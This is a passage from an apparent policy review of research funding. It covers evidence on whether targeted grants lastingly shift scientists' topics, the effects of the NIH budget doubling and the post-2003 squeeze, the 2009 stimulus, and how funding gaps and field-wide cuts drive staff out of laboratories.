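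The Norwegian and Swiss study largely avoids the chemist problem by following everything that PIs published before, during and after their grants. When Brady and colleagues described the data in 2025, the data also included a Danish foundation and covered more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programmes and more than 80,000 from 70 open ones. They calculated how much more or less likely each researcher was to publish on a topic after the award than before it, and used the changes among open grantees as a baseline.

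RoRI reports "no clear evidence" that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than open grants. Changes were gradual and similar in size for both. This agrees with the British result for the period after the grant, when the difference between the two groups was close to zero. The results for the grant period appear to conflict mainly because the British study covers only the grant's own papers for that period. The Norwegian and Swiss data also show the pattern the chemist would produce, with a gap between papers that acknowledged a targeted grant and researchers' complete output.

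*Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape*, in Science|Business, made the finding sound stronger by reporting that the study concluded targeted calls "don't shift what scientists study in the longer-term". RoRI's claim is about the difference between targeted and open grants. Holders of targeted grants may well have changed direction, if holders of open grants changed about as much.

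A lack of clear evidence for a difference also doesn't show that targeted calls make no difference. Showing that would take an estimate precise enough to rule out any shift a funder would care about, and RoRI's summary describes the result in words without giving a range for the effect. An average over many programmes can also hide a few successes. If 10 of 100 programmes had each permanently raised their topic's share of grantees' work by 20 percentage points, and the other 90 had done nothing, the average effect would be only 2 points.

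RoRI says the findings "do not suggest that targeted funding is ineffective". Funders use the term "targeted funding" for programmes with very different aims and designs, and some may have effects that publications don't show, such as patents or contracts with outside organisations.

Early in the analysis, Brady and colleagues reported that researchers' publications closely matched the topics of targeted funding. Such a match can occur even if the funding didn't change what anyone studied. If a programme on water management gives grants to people who already study water management, their papers will match its topic before, during and after the grant.

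European health research funding gives another reason to be cautious about relying on project descriptions. Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research*, analysed 26,510 projects funded by the European Union or the NIH. They sorted the projects into five kinds of research, from basic biomedical work to health management and policy, and compared 2008–2014 with 2015–2021. The EU wanted its collaborative programme to produce more research of direct use to patients and health systems, and the descriptions of the projects it funded moved markedly in that direction, towards diagnostics, whole populations and health systems. Projects under the NIH's more researcher-led schemes and the European Research Council, which lets scientists choose their topics, changed less and remained mostly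 basic.

The papers from the EU projects changed much less than the project descriptions, and basic biomedical research remained a central part of them. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues interpret this as a partial translation of the EU's priorities into results. The gap may also arise because applicants have an incentive to describe their plans in the language of the call. Another possible explanation is that a project can include both a basic laboratory and a team that works with hospitals, and the laboratory could publish more papers. The study classifies kinds of research rather than narrow topics, and it does not follow researchers after their grants. It is still relevant to persistence, because a funder that judges the original shift by project descriptions will overestimate how much change there was to persist.

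### Winners and rejected applicants in Sweden

Mancuso and Broström had data on both winners and rejected applicants from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which issues two or three targeted calls a year in science, engineering and medicine. For the 21 calls in the study, 931 researchers submitted 1,234 applications. The foundation's panels sent about half of these to outside reviewers, and 152 won funding.

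In the 2023 version of the study, applicants' work moved towards the call by 0.123 standard deviations more than the work of similar researchers who had not applied. For rejected applicants alone, the figure was 0.116. Winners moved 0.016 less than rejected applicants, which is too small to distinguish from no difference. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.03, so the data are hard to reconcile with winners moving, on average, much more than 0.05 further than rejected applicants.

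A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small. If the scores followed a normal curve, it would move a researcher from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile. Applicants also started much closer to the call than most researchers. The matched researchers in the study began about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average for everyone who could have applied, a gap more than five times the later shift.

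Mancuso and Broström attribute much of the shift to the ideas and contacts that people gain by writing a proposal. They cite Ayoubi and colleagues (2019), who followed 775 applicants to a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research. Both winners and losers later published more, drew on a wider range of knowledge and wrote papers with their fellow applicants.

Selection is the other likely explanation, since applicants may already have been moving towards the topic. Applicants and the matched non-applicants had followed similar trends before the call, but publications lag behind decisions, so this does not rule selection out.

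One of their further analyses could in principle help distinguish the two explanations. If applying changes people's research, applicants who put more work into their proposals should move further. Rejected applicants whose proposals had reached outside reviewers moved by 0.141 standard deviations, compared with 0.118 for those whose proposals had not. The difference is in the expected direction but well within the margin of error. It could also reflect selection, because the panels removed proposals that fitted the call poorly, and those applicants may have been less interested in the topic.

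Awarding grants by lottery among good applicants would show much more reliably whether the money made a difference. Everyone in the lottery would have written a proposal, though, so it would not show whether applying itself had an effect. To test that, a funder could invite a random selection of eligible researchers to apply and compare their later work with that of the researchers it did not invite.

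Rejected applicants also provide evidence on persistence, because they show what people do without the programme's money. The gap between them and non-applicants levelled off from the third year after the call, with no sign of a quick return to their old topics. Some had probably found other funding, but the result suggests that researchers interested enough to apply can often continue without the original funder. A winner's continued work on the topic after the grant is therefore weak evidence that the grant is the reason.

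In the final version of the study, Mancuso and Broström also found no significant difference between winners and losers. In the 2023 version, they suggested that a targeted grant works like a prize, rewarding people who are already well placed and encouraging others to compete. On this view, most of the change comes from the call itself, and funders could relax their checks on whether winners keep to their original plans. This advice is sound only if the call caused applicants to shift their research. If they would have done so anyway, the call changed little, and relaxing the checks would not help.

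Winners may have had little reason to keep moving towards the call. A panel that wants convincing preliminary results will tend to choose projects that are well under way, and project leaders may be thinking about what to do next by the time the money arrives. Among younger researchers, especially men, winners tended to move towards the call less than rejected applicants did. Mancuso and Broström tested a dozen traits, so some apparent differences could be due to chance. If the finding is real, it fits the argument that researchers with long careers ahead have more to gain from changing subject again.

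The study follows only the PIs. A grant may also have paid for students and postdoctoral researchers who went on to work on the topic in their own laboratories, and the comparison between winners and losers would miss much of their work. For 14% of the observations, the researcher had no score for that year because they had published nothing around that time, so Mancuso and Broström used the score from the nearest year that had one. This would tend to make researchers' interests look more stable than they were.

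### Energy calls that seek out newcomers

The American study is the most encouraging of the four for funders who want to change what scientists work on. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who had energy grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation (NSF) with matched controls. After funding, the grantees' research moved closer to the grant's topic than the controls' did.

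The effect was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a Department of Energy agency that funds risky research with large potential benefits. ARPA-E explicitly tries to attract scientists who are new to clean energy. General calls, such as those from the NSF's traditional directorates, led to less movement. Popp and colleagues conclude that an agency can bring new researchers to a topic if it sets out to do so.

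Part of this difference is to be expected. Researchers who propose their own topic in a general call usually choose something close to their existing work, so their topics change little. Newcomers to clean energy start further from the field, so their topics can change much more. The ARPA-E result still matters because most scientists in Myers's NIH data did not respond to calls far from their existing work. It suggests that a funder can reach more distant researchers if recruiting them is part of a programme's purpose.

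Selection could also explain much of the ARPA-E result. Scientists who apply to an agency that recruits newcomers have presumably already thought about changing subject. Unless the controls had applied for the same grants, the comparison resembles the Swedish one between applicants and non-applicants, which also showed a shift towards the call's topic. Comparing winners with rejected ARPA-E applicants would be a stricter test.

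The study is weak evidence of persistence because Popp and colleagues date the shift to the period "after funding", which can mean after the award or after the last payment. Papers from the grant years show only that scientists did the work they received money for. Finding out whether they stayed with the topic would require looking separately at the years after the grant, and preferably also separating out scientists who had won another energy grant.

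ARPA-E still exists, so a scientist who moved into clean energy under one of its grants could apply for another. In August 2026, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine urged Congress to keep funding the agency reliably, according to Lowry in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*.

The Sloan Foundation, which funded the research, noted that established researchers who respond to a new energy initiative may speed up progress there but abandon their previous subjects. If they later return, the old topic regains the people the new one loses, but a funder that measures only its own topic will see only the loss.

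### Why the results differ

The studies differ in their choice of comparison groups and papers, and also in how far the funders' topics were from researchers' existing work. The British study counted a BBSRC grant as targeted if it addressed one of the council's strategic priorities, such as resistance to antimicrobial drugs. The council considered relevance to these priorities when it assessed proposals, but otherwise judged targeted proposals by the same criteria as others. Some of the Swedish calls were on subjects as broad as applied mathematics and systems biology. Many researchers could answer such calls with minor changes to their plans, and would have had little reason to change their research again when the money ended.

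In another chapter of the thesis, Madsen studied 65,000 grants from seven British research councils and 15 Danish funders and found that targeted and open schemes funded research on many of the same topics. Private funders' priorities also matched the kinds of research that public councils supported. If several funders support the same topic, a researcher whose targeted grant runs out can apply elsewhere, and a researcher with an open grant may already be working on the targeted topic. This overlap would help researchers stay with the topic, but it would also make the effect of any one programme hard to detect.

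A narrow call on a neglected subject would probably cause a larger shift in research topic among those who accepted the money, and leave them with fewer sources of successor funding. None of the four studies sorts its programmes by how much other money was available for the topic after the grant. Doing so would better test what happens when targeted funding ends altogether.

*Specialisation and experience of research teams* cites the British and Swedish studies, along with Myers's, as evidence that targeted funding can temporarily draw researchers away from familiar subjects. This fits the British study best, because in Sweden the shift did not depend on winning a grant, and it levelled off instead of fading. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* also warns that temporary shifts could lead to less influential research, and refers to an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote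 a topic is to fund people who already work on it. A funder that follows this advice will see few grantees return to an earlier subject, because they were already working on the funded one. The topic will then gain researchers only if the grantees bring in students or colleagues.

The studies also measure different kinds of change. The British study measures how far researchers moved from their own past work. The Swedish and American studies measure closeness to the funder's topic, which can rise if a researcher adds a few relevant papers to otherwise unchanged work. The same researcher can therefore appear to have returned to earlier work on the first measure and to have stayed on the funder's topic on the second.

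The Swedish follow-up is also short, and some of the later papers it covers will report work that the grant paid for. The British study separates out such papers, which may be one reason it found that less of the shift remained.

Researchers in these countries could also still get money for their old subjects. In a chapter on Danish funding, Madsen and Kaare Aagaard suggest that funders may influence topics most through what they decline to fund, rather than through special programmes. If they are right, how many researchers return to their old subjects after a targeted grant depends partly on whether open funding is still available for those subjects.

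### How many researchers stayed

None of the four studies reports, among its main results, the share of researchers who continued working on the targeted topic. They report average changes, and the same average can come from very different individual outcomes. If a quarter of the original shift remains, every grantee may have kept a quarter of their shift, or a quarter of grantees may have kept all of theirs while the rest returned fully to their earlier topics. The second outcome may be better for the topic, because a few laboratories that work on it full time can train students and build up equipment more easily than many people who each write an occasional paper.

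Madsen's thesis ranks the British grantees by how much their mix of topics changed and reports what percentage of targeted and open grantees were in the quarter that changed most. Comparing papers from before the grant with the grant's own papers put 33.2% of targeted grantees and 24.2% of open grantees in that quarter. Comparing papers from before the grant with those from after it put 27.7% and 24.8% there. The gap between the two groups therefore fell from 9 percentage points to about 3.

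This figure of 3 in 100 does not measure how many grantees stayed on the funder's topic. It comes from before the matching, and a grantee whose work changed a great deal may have moved to a third subject. Grantees who already worked on the funder's topic, and still do, would not count as having changed. The British data could give a better answer, because the study also scores each grantee's later papers against the grant's papers. One could calculate the share of grantees whose later work was closer to the grant's papers than to their own earlier work, and compare it with the same share among holders of open grants.

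## The NIH budget doubling of 1998–2003 and the years after it

When a targeted grant ends, a researcher can often continue with money from another source. This became much harder for American biomedical researchers after 2003, because Congress, having doubled the NIH's entire budget in five years, let it fall behind inflation. The extra money was for medical research in general, so the episode is poor evidence on whether researchers stay with a topic. It is much better evidence on how a sudden end to budget growth affects the people and institutions that expanded because of it.

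A bipartisan coalition in Congress originally wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years, which requires growth of about 7% a year. According to Freeman and Van Reenen's *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), the Clinton administration chose five years instead, which requires about 15% a year. The budget figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The grant figures come from the NIH data book (2012) and cover research project grants, the NIH's main category of grants for individual projects, which includes its standard grant, the R01.

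| Fiscal year | Budget ($ billion) | Budget in 2024 dollars ($ billion) | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | 29.9 | 24,151 | 7,518 | 31% |
| 1999 | 15.6 | 33.1 | 26,408 | 8,556 | 32% |
| 2000 | 17.8 | 36.5 | 27,798 | 8,765 | 32% |
| 2001 | 20.5 | 40.5 | 28,368 | 9,098 | 32% |
| 2002 | 23.3 | 44.6 | 30,068 | 9,396 | 31% |
| 2003 | 27.2 | 50.2 | 34,710 | 10,393 | 30% |
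| 2004 | 28.0 | 50.0 | 40,861 | 10,052 | 25% |
| 2005 | 28.6 | 49.1 | 43,069 | 9,599 | 22% |
| 2006 | 28.6 | 46.8 | 45,688 | 9,128 | 20% |
| 2007 | 29.2 | 46.1 | 47,455 | 10,100 | 21% |
| 2008 | 29.6 | 44.7 | 43,467 | 9,460 | 22% |
| 2009 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 43,140 | 8,881 | 21% |
| 2010 | 31.2 | 44.5 | 45,983 | 9,455 | 21% |

The NIH budget rarely fell in cash terms. Most of its real decline came from inflation, and prices in biomedical research rise faster than consumer prices. Adjusted for biomedical research prices, the budget grew by 68% from 1998 to 2003, fell 11% by 2008 and reached its lowest point in 2015, 22% below the peak. It has never returned to its 2003 level, and in 2026 it is still about 10% lower.

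The success rate for NIH grant applications stayed at about 31% while the budget doubled. Applications rose by 44% between 1998 and 2003, slightly faster than awards, and the average new award grew from $255,000 to $338,000 a year. Over the next three years, the success rate fell by a third.

Everyone knew that the doubling would end in 2003, but few expected the budget to grow more slowly than inflation afterward, as it did. Elias Zerhouni, the NIH's director at the time, later said that people hadn't foreseen this even in their worst scenario. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (2015) cites evidence that biomedical scientists, including postdoctoral researchers (postdocs), also hadn't foreseen such a large increase in so short a time.

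### Universities hire and students arrive

Many American medical researchers depend on soft money, meaning their university expects them to pay their own salaries out of grants. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, Mike Lauer, who oversaw the NIH's grants to outside institutions from 2015, explains that a grant pays for a professor's time and adds overhead, a contribution to the university's buildings and administration. Universities therefore gain by taking on professors, graduate students and postdocs they couldn't afford to support from their own funds.

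The NIH budget grew by 15% a year during the doubling, which gave medical schools good reason to expand. The number of medical school faculty with PhDs rose by 48% between 1993 and its peak in 2004, according to *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* (Levitt, 2010). It fell by 1% over the next two years.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain why this kind of growth overshoots, using a model that economists normally apply to investment in factories:

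scientists this year = newcomers + (1 − δ) × scientists last year

Here δ is the share of scientists who leave each year. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year, so 50 newcomers a year keep its size constant. If it grows by 100 scientists a year for five years, it needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. In the sixth year, when growth stops, it needs only 75. Openings fall by more than half without any cuts, even though the field is 50% larger than when it started growing.

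Fast growth is also expensive. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that adjustment costs, such as the disruption of hiring staff and fitting out laboratories, rise more than proportionately with the size of the change. If each year's cost is the square of the number of new laboratories, opening ten in one year costs 100, while opening two a year for five years costs 5 × 2² = 20. The exact curve is an assumption, but they cite studies of companies that found higher adjustment costs for research than for other investment. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account in Issues in Science and Technology, they acknowledge that a sharp increase is sometimes better than steady growth. A slow increase delays the research, and the politicians who promised the increase may lose office before it is complete.

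The newcomers in the model take years to train, so many of them arrive too late. In *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013) used yearly figures on enrolment, pay, jobs and NIH support for students from 1999 to 2010 to test whether people starting a biomedical PhD looked ahead to the job market they would enter. Enrolment should track pay and job growth six years after students enrol if they forecast well, and current pay if they judge by present conditions. Economists call the second pattern cobweb expectations, after the cycles of glut and shortage it produces in farming.

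Enrolment followed pay and NIH funding at the time students started. A 1% rise in biomedical scientists' pay relative to other careers was associated with about 3.4% more new students, while pay six years later had no detectable effect. Each additional student with NIH support was associated with about one additional student starting that year. Professors with new grants need people to do the work, and they have places to offer regardless of what the job market will be like years later.

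These estimates use only eight yearly observations. Blume-Kohout and Clack used drug companies' earlier research spending as an outside influence on pay, to separate the effect of pay on enrolment from the effect of enrolment on pay. In the version of the analysis that also accounts for NIH support, that spending predicted pay only weakly. The 3.4% figure is therefore rough. The link with NIH support is more believable, because its size barely changed between versions and the reason for it is obvious.

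Enrolling more students did not reliably produce more scientists. When the share of students with NIH support rose by 1%, the number completing a PhD six years later fell by nearly 2% relative to enrolment, although this result comes from just five observations. Departments may have admitted weaker applicants, or students may have left when they saw the job market worsen.

Laboratories needed researchers before the new students could graduate, so they recruited abroad. Freeman and Van Reenen found that much of the increase in postdocs during the doubling came from foreign-born PhDs, about half of whom had trained outside the United States.

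### How old grants use up the money for new ones

An NIH grant usually runs for several years, and the agency pays for each year out of that year's budget. Most of each budget is therefore already committed to grants awarded in earlier years. In the example below, every grant lasts four years and costs the same amount each year. The budget starts at 100, rises by 20 a year for five years and then stays flat.

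| Year | Budget | Committed to earlier grants | Left for new grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 120 | 75 | 45 |
| 2 | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| 3 | 160 | 115 | 45 |
| 4 | 180 | 135 | 45 |
| 5 | 200 | 135 | 65 |
| 6 | 200 | 155 | 45 |
| 7 | 200 | 155 | 45 |
| 8 | 200 | 155 | 45 |
| 9 | 200 | 135 | 65 |

The money for new grants falls by 31% in year 6, even though the budget does not fall. If each grant costs 1 a year and the number of teams applying rises from 260 in year 5 to 300 in year 6, the success rate drops from 25% to 15%. The large group of grants awarded in year 5 all end together, which frees up money for new grants in year 9.

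The NIH's accounts show the same squeeze, which began before the doubling ended. Between 2000 and 2002, 87% of the growth in spending on research project grants went to later instalments of existing grants, and only about 10% went to competitive grants. From 2003 to 2006, instalments on existing grants grew by another $1 billion, while the money open to competition fell from $3.52 billion to $3.36 billion. After inflation, that was a 15% fall, about twice the fall in the NIH's total budget.

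The fall was smaller than in the example because the budget still rose slightly in cash terms and not all NIH grants run for four years. The agency also has some control over the payments it has already promised. In 2006 it cut payments on continuing grants by 2.35% and used the savings to fund more new researchers, which shifted part of the shortage to laboratories that already had grants.

A funder can avoid the drop by awarding less at the peak. In the example, a budget of 200 can support 50 of new grants a year indefinitely, so the funder could award 50 in year 5 instead of 65 and keep awarding 50 every year. It would have 15 left over in year 5, 10 in year 6 and 5 in year 7. But Congress normally gives the NIH its money for one year at a time, so the agency can't save a surplus. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small stabilisation payment to every grant, which universities would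 have to save and use to support researchers when budgets level off.

### Why applications kept rising

Applications for research project grants grew by 37% in the four years after the budget stopped growing, even though applicants' chances had fallen. Freeman and Van Reenen offer a simple model of this, in which each researcher needs one grant and can submit zero, one or two proposals. The very best researchers submit one, because they are almost sure to win. When the number of awards falls, more of the others submit a second to protect their laboratories.

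Submitting more proposals makes sense for each researcher, but it lowers the success rate further. If 100 researchers submit one proposal each for 30 grants, 30% of proposals succeed. If the funder then cuts the number of grants to 24 and everybody submits two proposals, only 12% succeed. The success rate has fallen by more than half, although the number of grants has fallen by only a fifth. Everyone has also spent twice as long writing proposals, which leaves less time to review other people's.

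Researchers submitted more often, averaging 1.7 proposals for each new R01 project that won funding in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The success rate fell most for first attempts, from 17% in 2003 to 8% in 2006.

But multiple submissions explain only part of the increase. According to the appendix to Freeman and Van Reenen's paper, the number of applicants for R01s and similar grants rose by 15% between 2003 and 2006, while the number of proposals per applicant in a given year rose by only 3%. Some of the additional applicants were reapplying after failing the year before, and yearly counts don't separate them from newcomers.

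Counts over longer periods largely remove this problem. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* reports that about 60,000 people applied for research project grants in the five years to 2003, and nearly 90,000 in the five years to 2015. The number who won at least one stayed at about 27,500. The share of applicants who won a grant therefore fell from roughly 46% to 31%, mainly because many more people applied.

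Applicants also turned to smaller grants. In 2003, the average new R21 award was $191,000, compared with $347,000 for an R01. R21 applications nearly doubled between 2003 and 2006 and accounted for 42% of the increase in applications for research project grants, slightly more than R01s did. This shift partly explains the fall in the overall success rate, but the rate for R01s alone fell just as far, from 30% to 20%.

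### Established and new researchers

The average age at which scientists won their first R01 rose from 35 in 1970 to 37 in the mid-1980s and almost 43 in 2005. Researchers aged 35 or under received 22% of these grants in 1980 and 3% in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute this to a longer trend in which young scientists spend more years as postdocs in older colleagues' laboratories, rather than to the doubling, which people often blame. They criticize the NIH for not using the money from the doubling to reverse the trend.

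The cliff itself cut awards to new and established researchers by similar proportions. For R01s and similar grants, Freeman and Van Reenen give these figures:

| | Applications, 2003 | Applications, 2006 | Awards, 2003 | Awards, 2006 | Success rate, 2003 | Success rate, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time applicants | 8,377 | 9,399 | 1,720 | 1,384 | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Previously funded applicants | 16,325 | 19,822 | 5,730 | 4,677 | 35.1% | 23.6% |

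Awards fell by 20% for first-time applicants and by 18% for others. The drop probably hurt people at the start of their careers more, because they had no earlier grant to support them while they reapplied. Postdocs were even worse off, because most couldn't apply for an R01 until they had a faculty job. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic posts in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected at most 20 to 30% of those in the 2000s to find academic research posts.

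People with good alternatives, such as physicians who could go back to treating patients, seem to have left research. The NIH's K08 and K23 awards give young physicians time away from patients to do research. In the NIH data, applications for the two awards together fell by about a third between 2005 and 2012, and *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists* reports a fall of the same size for the K08 alone.

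For scientists without a medical degree, the usual alternative was industry. Levitt followed postdocs who won competitive NIH fellowships between 1992 and 1994 and found that more of them ended up in companies than in tenured research posts at universities. They were lucky to be looking for jobs during both the doubling and a biotechnology boom. Those who trained during the doubling faced a harder market, especially after the 2008 recession.

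*Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* summarises two influential explanations of these problems, both of which hold that the doubling made an existing problem worse. In 2008 the demographer Michael Teitelbaum described a "structural disequilibrium" in which the demand for research money permanently exceeds the supply. Alberts and colleagues (2014) attributed the problems to a long-standing assumption, reinforced by the doubling, that funding would grow almost without limit.

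Between 1987 and 1999, mostly before the doubling, the number of postdocs per tenured professor in the life sciences rose from 0.54 to 0.77, which supports Teitelbaum and Alberts. Each professor has to train only one successor to keep the number of professors constant, but most train many more, so the system needs either continual growth or a steady flow of people into other work. If Teitelbaum and Alberts are right, a gentler end to the doubling would have delayed the shortage but not prevented it.

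### How much research the money bought

Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear sign that the doubling increased scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. The share of American scientific papers in biology and medicine did not increase either, although these fields' share of the country's spending on basic research had risen.

Jacob and Lefgren (2007) compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. The grant had only a small effect on how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. Unsuccessful applicants may have found money elsewhere, which was easier in that period than after 2003.

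None of this proves that the money was wasted, because nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. Some of the money may also have gone to higher pay, as Goolsbee's work on scientists' wages would predict. In *Doubling Down*, a response to a proposal to double the NIH budget again, Sampat (2023) calls the effects of the first doubling mixed. He argues that any future increase should come with experiments that test how best to spend it.

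### The stimulus money of 2009 and 2010

In February 2009, the month Freeman and Van Reenen warned about sudden surges in funding, Congress passed an economic stimulus law that gave the NIH more than $10 billion to award within two years. This was a third of the agency's regular budget for that year, and the budget figures at the start of this section exclude it. If the NIH had spread $10 billion evenly over the two years, its total funds would have fallen by about 15% in 2011.

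Applications for research project grants rose from 43,140 in 2009 to 49,592 in 2011, and the success rate fell from 21% to 18%. The timing suggests that people with expiring stimulus grants were looking for new ones. But the regular budget also shrank by 1% in 2011, and agency-wide totals can't show who submitted the additional applications.

The same thing happened more visibly at the National Science Foundation, which also received stimulus money. According to the National Science Board's *NIH and NSF research grant applications and funding success rates* (2018), the foundation made 6,999 awards in 2008, 10,011 in 2009 and 7,759 in 2011, while proposals rose from 33,643 in 2008 to 41,840 in 2011. The success rate rose from 21% to 28%, then fell to 19%. Applicants therefore had slightly worse chances after the stimulus than before it, even though the foundation was making more awards.

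Two years is too short to train a PhD student or justify a new building, so the stimulus probably did less than the doubling to expand permanent capacity. The rise in proposals suggests that even such a short boom can increase the demand for money after it ends.

### Whether research topics changed

The doubling targeted no particular topic, so researchers had no funded topic to abandon when growth stopped, though the mix of topics could still have changed. Busse, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *A thirty-year trend of increasing clinical orientation*, analysed more than 2.2 million NIH applications and awards from 1986 to 2017, and about 2.3 million papers that acknowledged NIH support. They counted standard subject terms to measure how far funding calls and papers dealt with humans rather than with animals or with molecules and cells.

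Both moved steadily towards human and clinical research. This shift began before the doubling, continued after it and did not change with the 2013 budget cuts, so Busse and colleagues conclude that booms and cuts alone can't explain it. Calls on topics chosen by the NIH supported most of the growth in clinical papers. Only a minority of these calls had money set aside, and those that did received a small share of applications throughout.

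The study can't establish that the calls caused the change, because clinical papers were already becoming more common before digital records of the calls begin. Its categories are also so broad that a laboratory could switch from one cancer gene to another, or from cancer to malaria, without any change in its score.

Spending by institute gives another rough measure of spending by topic, because each NIH institute covers a group of diseases or a field. The National Cancer Institute's share of project-grant money, for example, fell only slightly, from 16% in 1998 to 14% in 2006. The large exception was NIAID, which took on research into defence against biological weapons after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Its project grants grew from $1.7 billion in 2003 to $2.3 billion in 2006, which was more than half of all the growth at the NIH in those years. Project grants from the other institutes together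 fell by about 8% after inflation. A topic with strong political support can thus keep growing after a funding boom ends, which leaves less money for other topics.

The shortage also gave researchers a reason to stay with what they were doing. The success rate for applications to continue an existing R01 project fell from 49% in 2003 to 35% in 2006, while the rate for new projects fell from 24% to 16%. Applications to continue a project were about twice as likely to succeed as those for new projects in both years, and a laboratory close to closing is less able to risk the longer odds. Freeman and Van Reenen worried that scarcity would lead researchers to avoid big questions in favour of safe, fashionable ones, but offered this only as a possibility.

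When money runs out for a single topic, its researchers can move to related ones. After 2003, money was short across biomedical research, so changing topics did little to help researchers find funding.

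## Funding gaps, cuts and cancelled grants in individual laboratories

The funding shortage after 2003 affected nearly all biomedical laboratories at once, which makes it hard to tell its effect on any one of them. Economists have learned more from cases in which some laboratories lost funding while similar ones kept theirs. In these cases, junior staff usually leave first, while the principal investigator stays and looks for other funding.

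### A month without money

An R01 grant pays for four or five years of work, after which the PI can apply to renew it. A successful renewal can still start late if Congress passes the federal budget late or the PI has to revise and resubmit the application. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used these delays to study what happens when a laboratory's funding stops briefly. They counted a renewal as interrupted if at least 30 days passed between the end of the old funding and the start of the new. About a fifth of the R01s renewed between 2005 and 2018 had such a gap, and the median gap was 88 days.

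*Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020), an earlier study by the lead author, used university accounts to measure how laboratories' spending changes when their funding is interrupted. Over the two years around the date their grant expired, interrupted laboratories with only one R01 spent on average 26% less a month than uninterrupted ones, and 94% less at the lowest point. Their spending started to fall before the grant expired and caught up with that of uninterrupted laboratories about nine months after expiry. Laboratories with several R01s kept their spending stable.

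When a laboratory loses funding, most of the savings have to come from wages. A year before its grant expired, the median laboratory with one R01 spent $13,900 a month on staff and $900 on suppliers, so buying fewer supplies would save little.

Tham and colleagues then used US tax and earnings records to follow about 4,200 people from 600 single-R01 laboratories. They compared changes in employment between laboratories with and without a funding gap. After a gap, the chance that someone had no US earnings rose by 3 percentage points, or about 40%, and stayed higher for at least five years. For graduate students and postdocs, the rise was 6.1 points. There was no detectable effect on faculty.

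People who disappear from tax records may have stopped working or moved abroad. Tham and colleagues used the 2020 census to check which, and estimate that about half of the people whom the gaps pushed out of US employment had left the country. Among students and postdocs the share was 70%, or roughly four of the six extra departures per 100 people. Of these students and postdocs, 96% published less actively afterwards, so most did not simply continue their research elsewhere. Among people who kept working in the US, those from interrupted laboratories earned 20% less than their peers.

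Interruptions had no effect on jobs or earnings in laboratories with several R01s. This makes it more likely that the missing money caused the departures, because most other differences between interrupted and uninterrupted laboratories would have affected both single-R01 laboratories and those with several. Poor performance is also an unlikely explanation, because the interrupted single-R01 laboratories had published more than the others beforehand (12.4 papers a year compared with 9.1).

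Every project in the study eventually got its renewal, but the laboratories had still lost some of the people who knew how to do the work and might have continued it in laboratories of their own. Researchers who track only PIs' publications would miss this loss and might well conclude that the topic had survived without difficulty.

Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. One likely reason is that people start looking for other jobs when renewal becomes uncertain, before the money runs out. One PI told Tham and colleagues that a union contract required six months' warning to staff whose funding was not yet secure. Another said a technician had already taken a new job when the grant arrived. Universities sometimes offer bridge funding, but the PIs said it was usually too small to keep people. A funder that wants to preserve a team should therefore decide on renewal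 early. The study leaves out laboratories whose renewals failed altogether, and these presumably lost more people.

### When a whole field loses federal money

A PI whose grant is late may get through the gap, but a cut to an entire field also makes replacement funding harder to find. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues studied fields in which total federal funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. They defined a field by the federal programme that paid for it, such as "Cardiovascular Diseases Research". Their data covered 22 universities from 2001 to 2017 and included about 1,300 people funded mainly by an affected programme and 16,700 funded mainly by programmes without such a cut.

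Funding in the affected fields fell by about half on average but was back to its earlier level in less than three years. Individual researchers' federal funding fell by about 28% and stayed low. All the effects came from people who had not won a new award shortly before the cut and were therefore more likely to need one when there was least money. By the time the field's budget recovered, some had presumably lost their students or started working with companies, which would have made it harder to win the next grant.

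Private money replaced part of what they lost. In fields that received any private funding, it rose by 29%, and researchers' total funding fell by only 14%. The kind of work they produced also changed:

| Outcome after the cut | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of publications | Down about 15% |
| Yearly chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled, from 0.23% |
| Yearly chance of founding a high-tech company | Down about 80% |
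| Chance of working at a university | Down about 30%, from a base of 50% |

The lost publications were mostly basic research and papers that would have attracted many citations. The extra patents tended to get few citations, and more of them belonged to companies. The estimate for publications is much noisier than the one for patents, although the fall in basic research is clearer.

Babina and colleagues' results suggest one way a topic can survive but become less visible in publications. Industry contracts usually give the sponsor broad rights over the results, whereas federal grants leave researchers free to publish or commercialise them. A chemist who continues the same work for a company may therefore publish less of it, and would appear from a count of papers to have partly left the topic. The study did not measure whether researchers stayed with their topics.

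Unlike the temporary cuts in that study, the US military's withdrawal from university research in the 1970s was permanent and had political causes. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) reports that military funding fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Research output fell, as did the numbers of university scientists and new PhDs. Early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry.

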